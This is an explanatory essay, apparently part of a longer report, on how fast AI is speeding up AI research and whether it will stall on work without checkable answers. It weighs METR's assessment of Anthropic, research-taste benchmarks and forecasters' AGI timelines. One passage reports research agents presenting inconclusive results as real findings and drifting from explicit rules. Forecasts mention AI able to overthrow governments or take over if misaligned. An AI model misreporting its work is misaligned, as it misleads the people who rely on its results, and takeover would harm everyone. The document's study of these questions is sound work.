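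Kwa found larger uncertainties in the code itself. AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, so he lowered his estimate to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early METR trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the true figure for Anthropic were 1.8, its eightfold increase in code would shrink to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output would be about twofold, compared with his central estimate of 2.5x.

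More productive researchers still need compute for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, making labour 2.5 times as productive speeds up research on algorithms by 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7x. To double the speed of that research without more compute, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress takes more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress, because better algorithms are only part of the growth in effective compute. Effective compute was growing twelvefold a year, so doubling that pace means growing 144-fold a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms must improve 36-fold instead of threefold, which is more than three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

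Cotra uses a slightly lower range, two to three times. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers who work faster also use up the easier ideas sooner, so she estimates that after several months of accelerated progress they would need to be about ten times as fast as without AI. She compares this to a company whose employees live through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many employees.

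Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12x from the company's internal models. But people judge their own productivity badly. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) also concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

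These estimates still differ. On Greenblatt's formula and the growth rates above, Kwa's 2.5x gain in labour would speed up overall progress only about 1.3x, the bottom of METR's plausible range. Part of the difference may be real change, because Kwa used figures from the spring and METR's assessment ended in late October. Kwa also assumed that AI gave no help outside coding. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8x to 3.2x, still far below 10x.

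Controlled trials are the natural way to settle this, but they have become hard to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a follow-up to the early trial gave no reliable figure because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who expected to benefit most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would have understated AI's effect. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

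METR has since run a pilot comparing two models. Researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. This is direct evidence that newer models help researchers more, but it covers a single task with an easily measured result and cannot show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

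### How much research AI does by itself

Companies have also begun to publish figures for work that AI leads or completes. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that in October its agents finished 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

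Both figures rose quickly, but they do not measure the speed of research directly. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their old pace, Anthropic's research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect is probably larger because AI also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic also used its own models' ratings to produce the estimate, and a task that Claude leads may still take a lot of a supervisor's time.

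OpenAI's result depends on which tasks researchers chose to hand over. They presumably held back many they expected an agent to fail, so 46% is probably too high for two-to-four-hour research tasks in general. Success also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. When an agent fails more than half the time, someone has to find the failures, which may take nearly as long as doing the work.

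Mowshowitz reports that Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's figures, which would have Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and the research close to fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published figures gives similar dates, reaching 50% in February 2027 and 90% around December. The last few per cent may take longer than a straight line suggests, since people will hand over the easiest tasks first and further progress will depend on the harder ones.

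### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

If AI produced ten times as many ideas but the number of chips stayed the same, each idea would get a tenth of the compute, or nine out of ten would have to wait. Greenblatt's formula may overstate the benefit of extra labour in this case, because under it more labour always helps, however scarce compute becomes. Tadepalli notes that a shortage of either labour or compute limits how useful the other is, since researchers without compute cannot find out which ideas work. If each idea needs some minimum amount of compute, extra AI labour would eventually add almost nothing.

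A commenter on Kwa's note described something similar in product development. AI let the commenter's team test more ideas at lower cost, but the team found good ones about as often as before. Faster coding had exposed another limit, the supply of good ideas.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, and the conclusion covers only the period to late 2027, when compute is likely to be growing fast anyway. The finding therefore makes the early forecast more plausible but has little bearing on what would happen after 2028.

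Another reply is that AI needs only to offset slower growth in compute, which is easier than replacing compute. Suppose growth in all kinds of compute falls from 3x to 1.5x a year. With Greenblatt's value for α and past algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year, research labour would have to grow about 2.8x a year to keep algorithms improving at their old rate, compared with the roughly 1.6x that hiring alone has provided. To make up for slower growth in training compute as well, it would have to grow about 6x a year.

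Recent growth has come close to what this would take. In Kwa's figures, code per contributor at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. His simplest estimate takes the square root of the annualised growth, which implies that each researcher's output was growing about 3.2x a year. Staff was growing 1.6x a year, so total research labour was growing about fivefold a year.

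Keeping that up for years would be much harder than doing it for six months. AI achieved most of the gain by taking over coding, which it can do only once. The next gains have to come from choosing experiments, interpreting unclear results and deciding when to abandon a project. AI could prevent the slowdown Todd describes if it learns to do these things while compute is still growing quickly. If it learns them only after 2030, progress will already have slowed, and companies will have fewer new chips to test its ideas on.

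Better algorithms also don't make it faster to build a chip factory. AI research could lead to better chip designs and bring in money to build more chips, but in the first few years most of its effect would have to come from using existing chips better.

### Checkable tasks and missing evidence

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR says its connection to wider abilities is uncertain. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its finding that several measures of AI progress sped up around 2024. AI may have improved less at tasks whose answers are harder to check. Benchmarks could therefore show a doubling while AI's ability to run a research project improved at its old pace.

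This objection is weaker for AI research than for most work, because much of that research can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that AI will complete software projects that would take a person years, provided they are easy to check and need few new ideas. It still puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%.

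The greatest difficulty is that outsiders cannot repeat METR's work. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to work out whether αλ is greater than β. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

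METR had some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR was also free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. It acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

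Mowshowitz thinks the redactions suggest that the case for acceleration is stronger than the public version. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, considers it the most important news about AI risk in years. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Readers who trust METR have good reason to believe that AI is substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, but much less reason to be confident that the speedup is 1.7x rather than 1.3x.

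Mowshowitz points out that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Only the scores of unreleased models rule that out. If Anthropic releases models of similar strength in 2027, outsiders will be able to partly check whether the faster pace continued after Mythos.

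## The argument that AI will stall on work without checkable answers

METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast applies only to well-specified tasks. The strongest case for a stall starts from that limit. In 80,000 Hours' account of it, AI will probably become superhuman at clearly defined work, including much of mathematics and programming, but will stay poor at work that is ill-defined, takes months and depends on a lot of context. Most professional jobs include a good deal of such work, so people would remain the bottleneck in business and science, and AI would remain a tool, though a very good one.

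### Why this work is hard to train

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a way to score each one. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, so a model can practise on millions of programming problems. A company that adopts a new strategy may wait two years for the result, and even then nobody can be sure whether the strategy or the market was responsible. Pretraining helps little, because the internet has many finished reports but few records of how their authors chose the question or why they abandoned earlier drafts.

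Some sceptics expect AI to improve more slowly at work without checkable answers than at checkable work. Others accept that it may improve just as fast, but think it starts so far behind that four more years won't be enough. A rough calculation suggests that the rate matters much more than the starting point. On real research tasks inside OpenAI, the 80% time horizon was about 16 minutes. If it doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure for its own tasks, it would pass 2,700 hours in four years, well over a working year. If it doubled every seven months, as horizons on METR's tasks did before 2024, it would reach only 31 hours. At the faster pace, starting ten times lower would add about a year, so a low starting point alone would delay the fast scenario but not prevent it.

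### What partial automation is worth

Suppose a software engineer spends half the working week writing code and AI makes that half ten times faster. The other half, which goes on deciding what to build and coordinating with colleagues, takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 + 5 = 55, so the engineer's output rises about 1.8 times. The general formula is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

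S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10x faster | That share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
| 70% | 2.7x | 3.3x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 10x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 20x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 100x |

Once AI codes ten times as fast as the engineer, further progress in coding adds very little to output. Making the coding instant would only raise output from 1.8x to 2x. If AI instead made the other, messier half of the job 1.5 times as fast, output would rise to 2.6x.

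The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. In practice, people change the mix when part of the work gets faster. A researcher who can get code quickly might run five quick tests instead of spending a day deciding which one to run. The formula Kwa used for Anthropic's researchers allows for some of this. Under that formula, coding ten times as fast would raise output only about 3.2 times, though that is much more than the fixed-mix formula gives.

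### How unfinished automation could end in a stall

According to 80,000 Hours, the remaining steps are economic. Once companies have automated the checkable work that people do on computers, AI developers have little left to sell. Their revenue stops growing, free models catch up with the paid ones and cut into profits, and developers can no longer justify larger investments in research. Progress slows as it would after a funding crash, but the cause is a limit on what the models can do.

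How soon revenue would reach such a ceiling depends on how much checkable work there is. 80,000 Hours puts the world's white-collar wages at roughly $25 trillion a year. If, for illustration, 30% of this work were checkable and competition let AI companies collect only a fifth of what employers used to pay for it, the ceiling would be $1.5 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue was $105 billion in August 2026, and if it tripled each year it would reach the ceiling in early 2029. Halving the ceiling would bring the date forward by only seven or eight months.

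Today's revenue growth is weak evidence against a stall, because sales would triple every year in both scenarios until the checkable work ran low. In a stall, growth could then slow within a year or so.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that investment would fall. On the same figures, the work that AI could not yet do would still be worth $17.5 trillion a year, so investors would have a very strong reason to keep funding attempts to automate it. They would probably do so as long as each new model was visibly better at that work than the last. AI would stall only if its progress on messy work looked hopeless, or at least very slow, at about the time that revenue leveled off.

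### Evidence that judgement lags behind

Most benchmarks cannot test the argument because their tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. For their November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added some tasks that are not. In one, models had to design a new evaluation of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

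METR's rating of models at designing evaluations has also improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The new rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR would need in practice. Faisal adds that the report contains few judgement tasks, so it is difficult to predict how fast models will improve at them.

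METR (2026) had seen the same weakness in June, when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By November, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 substantially better at verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

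The most detailed evidence comes from a study of whole research projects, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in far more depth than an ordinary reviewer.

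The agents did all the engineering without help, but made little headway on the questions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, but they tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the inconclusive results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

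The agents also had AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats. Current models can evidently recognise much of what is wrong with research, even when they do not act on it. This is mildly encouraging for developers, because they can train on criticism that a model can produce. Wasted time and money should be even easier to correct, since a program can check how much of a budget an agent used.

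Two failures are too few to show how often agents would fail in general. An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question, though the scores were so low that bias probably did not decide the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same faults when they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the main runs used Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

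Two narrower tests suggest that AI is particularly weak at choosing what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. On the 92 pairs where the researchers had firm views, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with their verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI's ideas in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

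### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly rather than stall, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Their main claim is that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that this will determine how fast society changes. In medicine, for instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found faster ways to run them.

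There is good evidence that the gap exists, but not that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues cite the study of the two research papers, in which all three of them took part, as evidence of growth, but a single round of tests cannot show a trend. METR's ratings for evaluation design rose over the past year, but a rise on one scale cannot show whether AI improved more on checkable work over the same period.

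Naam cites some evidence of a trend. The length of employee tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated chart or the *AI 2027* scenario would have predicted. Naam also lists critics' objections, including that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees hand over cannot be done as described, no model will reach 80% success, however capable it is. OpenAI's other figures look more encouraging, since its agents' success rate on assigned tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

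### Evidence that AI can learn judgement

Research taste is the skill sceptics most often expect AI to lack. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark measures the last two with eight open-ended tasks typical of research at leading AI companies. The model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. A model therefore gains no advantage from being better at writing code.

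A model that reaches an expert's result using half as much computing for its experiments is scored as having twice the expert's taste. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

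This is the best evidence against a permanent weakness in judgement. It also matters for the shortage of chips, because choosing better experiments has the same effect as having more computing power to run them. Under Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, multiplying experimental compute by 2.3 would speed up software research by about 1.45x (1.06x to 1.9x across the confidence interval). A company would get the full benefit only if its researchers had been choosing experiments no better than the experts in the benchmark, and if the skill carried over to much larger experiments.

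Sceptics can point to another result in the same study. Sherburn found that AI has become much faster at reaching the level of a good human researcher, but its final performance is improving no faster than before, still doubling every 14.6 months.

*TasteVal* also gives the model a fixed problem and a score to improve. That probably explains much of the difference from the two rejected papers, where the agents got no feedback on whether they were getting closer to an answer. Stronger models may explain some of it too. Together, the studies suggest that current AI is good at deciding what to try next when it can see whether the last attempt worked, but much worse at deciding what is worth attempting or when the evidence is sufficient.

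Evidence of progress outside research is broader but less rigorous. According to 80,000 Hours, METR has found similar rates of improvement on the messier tasks in its collection, and scores on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work, are rising quickly. In January 2026 the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said that AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences and was garbage after that. By May he was saying that agents did in hours or days work that usually took weeks or months for people at his firm with master's degrees and doctorates in finance. This is one executive's impression, and a computer can check many parts of financial analysis, but the change would be hard to explain if AI had improved only at mathematics and code.

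Developers can also produce some of the missing training signal by having AI grade AI's work, since recognising a good strategy is usually easier than inventing one. The *TASTE* figures give a rough idea of how many judgements this would take. If agreement with the researchers' labels measured accuracy, a grader that was right 60% of the time would need about ten times as many independent judgements as one that was right 77% of the time to identify the better proposal with the same confidence. Companies could afford that. The greater problem is that one model's judgements are not independent. If it consistently rates confident writing above sound method, a thousand more judgements will repeat the mistake, and a model trained on them will learn to write confidently rather than to choose sound methods.

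### Whether AI must learn on the job

Patel's 2025 case for later AGI rests on a different weakness, which is that a language model starts each session as it started the last one. People become useful at work over months, by picking up context, noticing their own mistakes and adjusting. Patel compared the model's situation to a saxophone class where each student is sent away at the first mistake and the next student gets written notes, so that nobody learns to play, however good the notes are.

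In *Thoughts on AI progress*, a December 2025 essay that 80,000 Hours cites, Patel also based an argument on how AI companies spend money. They were paying for practice environments that taught models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He reasoned that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job.

METR's time horizons do not measure this ability, because they compare models with people who are new to each project.

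One possible answer is that models may not need to learn as people do if they can work with enough information at once. 80,000 Hours suggests that more pretraining and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at one time) might be sufficient. At its conversion rate of 300 tokens per minute of human thought, a million-token window holds about seven working days, and a full working year would take 36 million tokens. Models can work beyond the window by writing notes and summaries, as people do, but they have to judge what will matter later. Even within six days, the agents in the two research projects drifted from explicit rules about exploration time and paper length.

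Researchers may also solve the problem directly. 80,000 Hours reports that they are now concentrating on models' inability to learn from small amounts of data or to keep updating themselves after training. People learn messy jobs within a few decades of life, so such learning is possible in principle. The main dispute is whether AI needs an ordinary new method, of the kind that has appeared every year or two, or a breakthrough on the scale of deep learning.

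Patel revised his forecast in November 2026, so the two essays are better read as a clear statement of the problem than as his current view of when AGI will arrive. In them, he also argued that if models could learn on the job, copies of one model could pool what each had learned in a different job, which no human workforce can do. He thought this might produce something like superintelligence fairly quickly, even without further advances in algorithms. If developers solve learning on the job, an apparent stall could therefore turn into the fast scenario with little warning.

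### Whether the data can arrive only slowly

Even a model that learned well could lack the data it needs. The worry is that AI will excel at whatever developers can measure in the laboratory, but that many important tasks can be learned only from years of real-world data, which companies cannot collect until AI is in wide use. 80,000 Hours cites *The Goodhart Singularity* for this objection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

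More computing power does not shorten that wait. Suppose the outcome of a decision takes a year to become clear. A company could run 100,000 copies of a model in 100,000 businesses, but it would still have to wait a year for the results. If the model needed five rounds of trial and improvement, the process would take five years, even if the training in each round took an afternoon. Physical work adds a further delay because somebody has to build and install the robots first.

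The reply that 80,000 Hours pairs with it, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, disputes only that such delays would stop AI from rapidly improving itself. AI research is a favourable case because many of its experiments finish within hours or days, they run entirely on computers, and the companies that need the data own the machines. AI could become excellent at AI research while still mediocre at running a business, and then look for ways to learn from fewer examples. 80,000 Hours also notes that better simulated environments have been a major source of recent progress, which reduces the need for real data in at least some kinds of work.

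The reply is convincing for the parts of AI research that give quick results. It is less convincing for decisions such as which line of research to back for the next two years, because their outcomes take as long to appear as those of a business strategy. The objection remains strong for the wider economy. 80,000 Hours thinks most bottlenecks of this kind can eventually be overcome, but accepts that they could delay AGI into the late 2030s.

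The case for a stall therefore depends most on whether judgement is a lasting obstacle in AI research. If AI could do everything an AI researcher does but remained weak at managing people or negotiating contracts, the research feedback loop could still start, and the resulting models might overcome those weaknesses. METR's evaluation-design task, the two rejected papers and the *TASTE* comparisons all concern AI research, so they matter more to the argument than AI's difficulties in most other jobs.

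### Observations that would separate the two scenarios

Both scenarios predict more mathematical proofs and longer horizons on checkable tasks. The table lists some results from 2027 that would tell them apart.

| What to watch | If AI stalls on judgement | If the fast scenario is right |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation-design task | Ratings stay near "borderline" | METR begins to use AI's designs in its own research |
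| Agents working on unpublished research questions | The engineering improves, but the original authors still reject the papers | The original authors would accept some of the papers |
| Choosing between research proposals | The best models stay close to 60% agreement | They approach the human figure of 77% |
| *TasteVal* | Models reach expert level ever faster, but final results improve at the old rate | Final results start to improve faster too |
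| Tasks that OpenAI's staff assign to agents | Success rises mainly on routine work such as monitoring training runs | Success also rises on work that needs judgement |
| Revenue | Growth fades as coding and similar markets fill up | Sales keep growing quickly in other kinds of work |

The research papers are the hardest test to pass by training on the test itself, because each question is new and the graders know the subject. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and stronger models. The two failures so far leave almost any success rate possible, but if agents failed on 20 papers in a row, their true success rate on similar questions would very probably be below 14%. Only a few accepted papers would be needed to show that agents can sometimes succeed, as long as every attempt was reported.

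## What forecasters predict and how their past forecasts fared

Most of the results that could show whether AI progress is stalling or following the fast scenario will not arrive before late 2027, but several forecasters have already changed their dates. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development.

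Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, has moved less. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, five years earlier than the date he gave in 2025 for remote work. The latest dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results.

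| Forecaster | Issued | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
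| Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Todd, for 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | Transformative AI | 40% fast, 30% medium (before 2036), 30% other |
| Ord, for Forethought | 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
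| LEAP superforecasters | June 2026 | AGI, as LEAP defines it | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | June 2026 | AGI, as LEAP defines it | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. If it does, the median expert sees a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the other 20%, the experts would give even odds of AGI arriving by the late 2050s. They answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before most of the year's results in mathematics and six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

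### Who moved in November and who did not

METR's assessment was the biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

Patel gives METR's finding some weight, but relies more on an analogy with mathematics. Ord has objected that AI is automating proof while showing very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a list of settled conjectures has limited value to them, whereas an AI company mainly wants a training method that works better, whether or not anyone understands why. Patel thinks persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields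 would be enough to find many such methods, and cites a researcher who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in print.

The analogy is good for the many improvements a company can test by training a small model. It is weaker for research whose success is hard to score, where agents did badly in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Patel still says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models' poor ability to learn holds them back at ordinary work, but he has changed his mind about whether they need that ability to speed up AI research.

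Karthik Tadepalli moved the other way. He first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings on how far AI is automating AI research, then argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people were reading too much into them. People who forecast late dates mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because they think it requires data from outside the laboratory. METR's report has no evidence about that step, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

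Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. He infers a speed-up of about 1.3x from these answers. The comparison is useful but somewhat unfair, because it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

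Mowshowitz takes a position between these two. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. But he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

### How much of the spread comes from different thresholds

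The choice of threshold affects the forecast date most for people who expect slow progress. Erdil once put at least ten years between the automation of remote work and much faster economic growth. Kokotajlo's August dates for an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher were only about a year apart, because he expects each milestone to bring the next one quickly. The choice of threshold hardly changes the date for people who share his view.

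Different capability thresholds cannot explain the gap between the LEAP and AI Futures Project forecasts. LEAP's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The AI Futures Project's top-expert-dominating AI must beat the very best people at virtually everything, which is harder. Yet Lifland and colleagues put the chance of reaching that harder target before 2028 at 35–65%, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of reaching the easier one by 2039. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree it qualifies, which might account for a few years of the gap, but not most of it.

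The conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil offers the clearest comparison because both estimated the chance of the same event, an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil attributed the difference mainly to Kokotajlo's expectation that AI will keep improving itself through many factors of ten on a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify much confidence. This is the dispute over whether αλ exceeds β.

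Their medians are more than a decade apart, but the forecasters disagree less than that gap suggests. Erdil gives a 20% chance before 2029 and a median of 2040. If "full automation" and AI that beats every expert count as the same event, those figures imply a yearly chance of about 10% until the end of 2028 and about 4% after that. Erdil's forecast, though late, therefore has roughly the early peak and long tail that follow from Todd's argument. This reading depends on the 20% figure, however. At another point Erdil gave a range of 10–20%, and at 10% the yearly chance would be a steady 5%, with no early peak.

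People who share both a threshold and a model still disagree. In August, the three authors of the AI Futures Project's update gave these dates for an automated coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
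| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their early dates are five months apart and their late dates are 40 years apart, so they disagree mostly about what happens if AI does not arrive soon. LEAP's first results were similar on a much larger scale. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

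Some of the remaining spread comes from the forecasts' assumptions. Christiano, Todd and the AI Futures Project all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Someone who accepted Christiano's one-in-three estimate but saw a 25% chance of an effective slowdown would put the overall probability at 25% (three-quarters of one-third).

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are also easy to confuse with forecasts of its effects. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes a forecast that gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The commenter offered to bet against it at three to one, reasoning that if the forecast were right, employment in those jobs would have to be collapsing by the end of that year. The forecaster could be right about the AI and still lose the bet, because employers would need time to adopt it.

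A forecast with no threshold can hardly be wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report does grade its own predictions each year, and it rated two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that choosing between early and late dates is a mistake. He says that very capable people have studied the subject for years and still disagree, and that they draw on evidence and rules of thumb from different fields, which nobody can judge as a whole. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to assume that their peers are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than they do, although among equals that happens half the time.

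Even modest doubt noticeably lowers a confident forecast. Suppose someone is convinced that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, but allows a one-in-four chance that Erdil's view is better. Their overall probability is at most 80% (0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 20%).

Ord adds that many experts' forecasts are already broad. When Ord wrote the essay, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave at least a 10% chance to dates after 2050, so a policymaker who heard only "four years" would have badly misunderstood his forecast.

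Since then, the gap between experts' dates has narrowed in years but not in proportion. In 2023, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates for when AI would be able to do nearly all remote jobs were 36 years apart, and Erdil expected a wait ten times as long as Kokotajlo did. Now Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, a gap of 13 years. The ratio between their waits is no smaller than it was, so the disagreement has lasted, as Ord's argument requires.

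Ord's own distribution has held up less well. His 80% interval begins at three years, which leaves only a 10% chance of transformative AI before then. Even Erdil now gives 10–20% to a software-driven explosion in a similar period. Averaging the top of Erdil's range with 50% for Kokotajlo would put 35% on the years before 2029. A forecaster can therefore follow Ord's reasoning and still put much more weight on the near future than he did.

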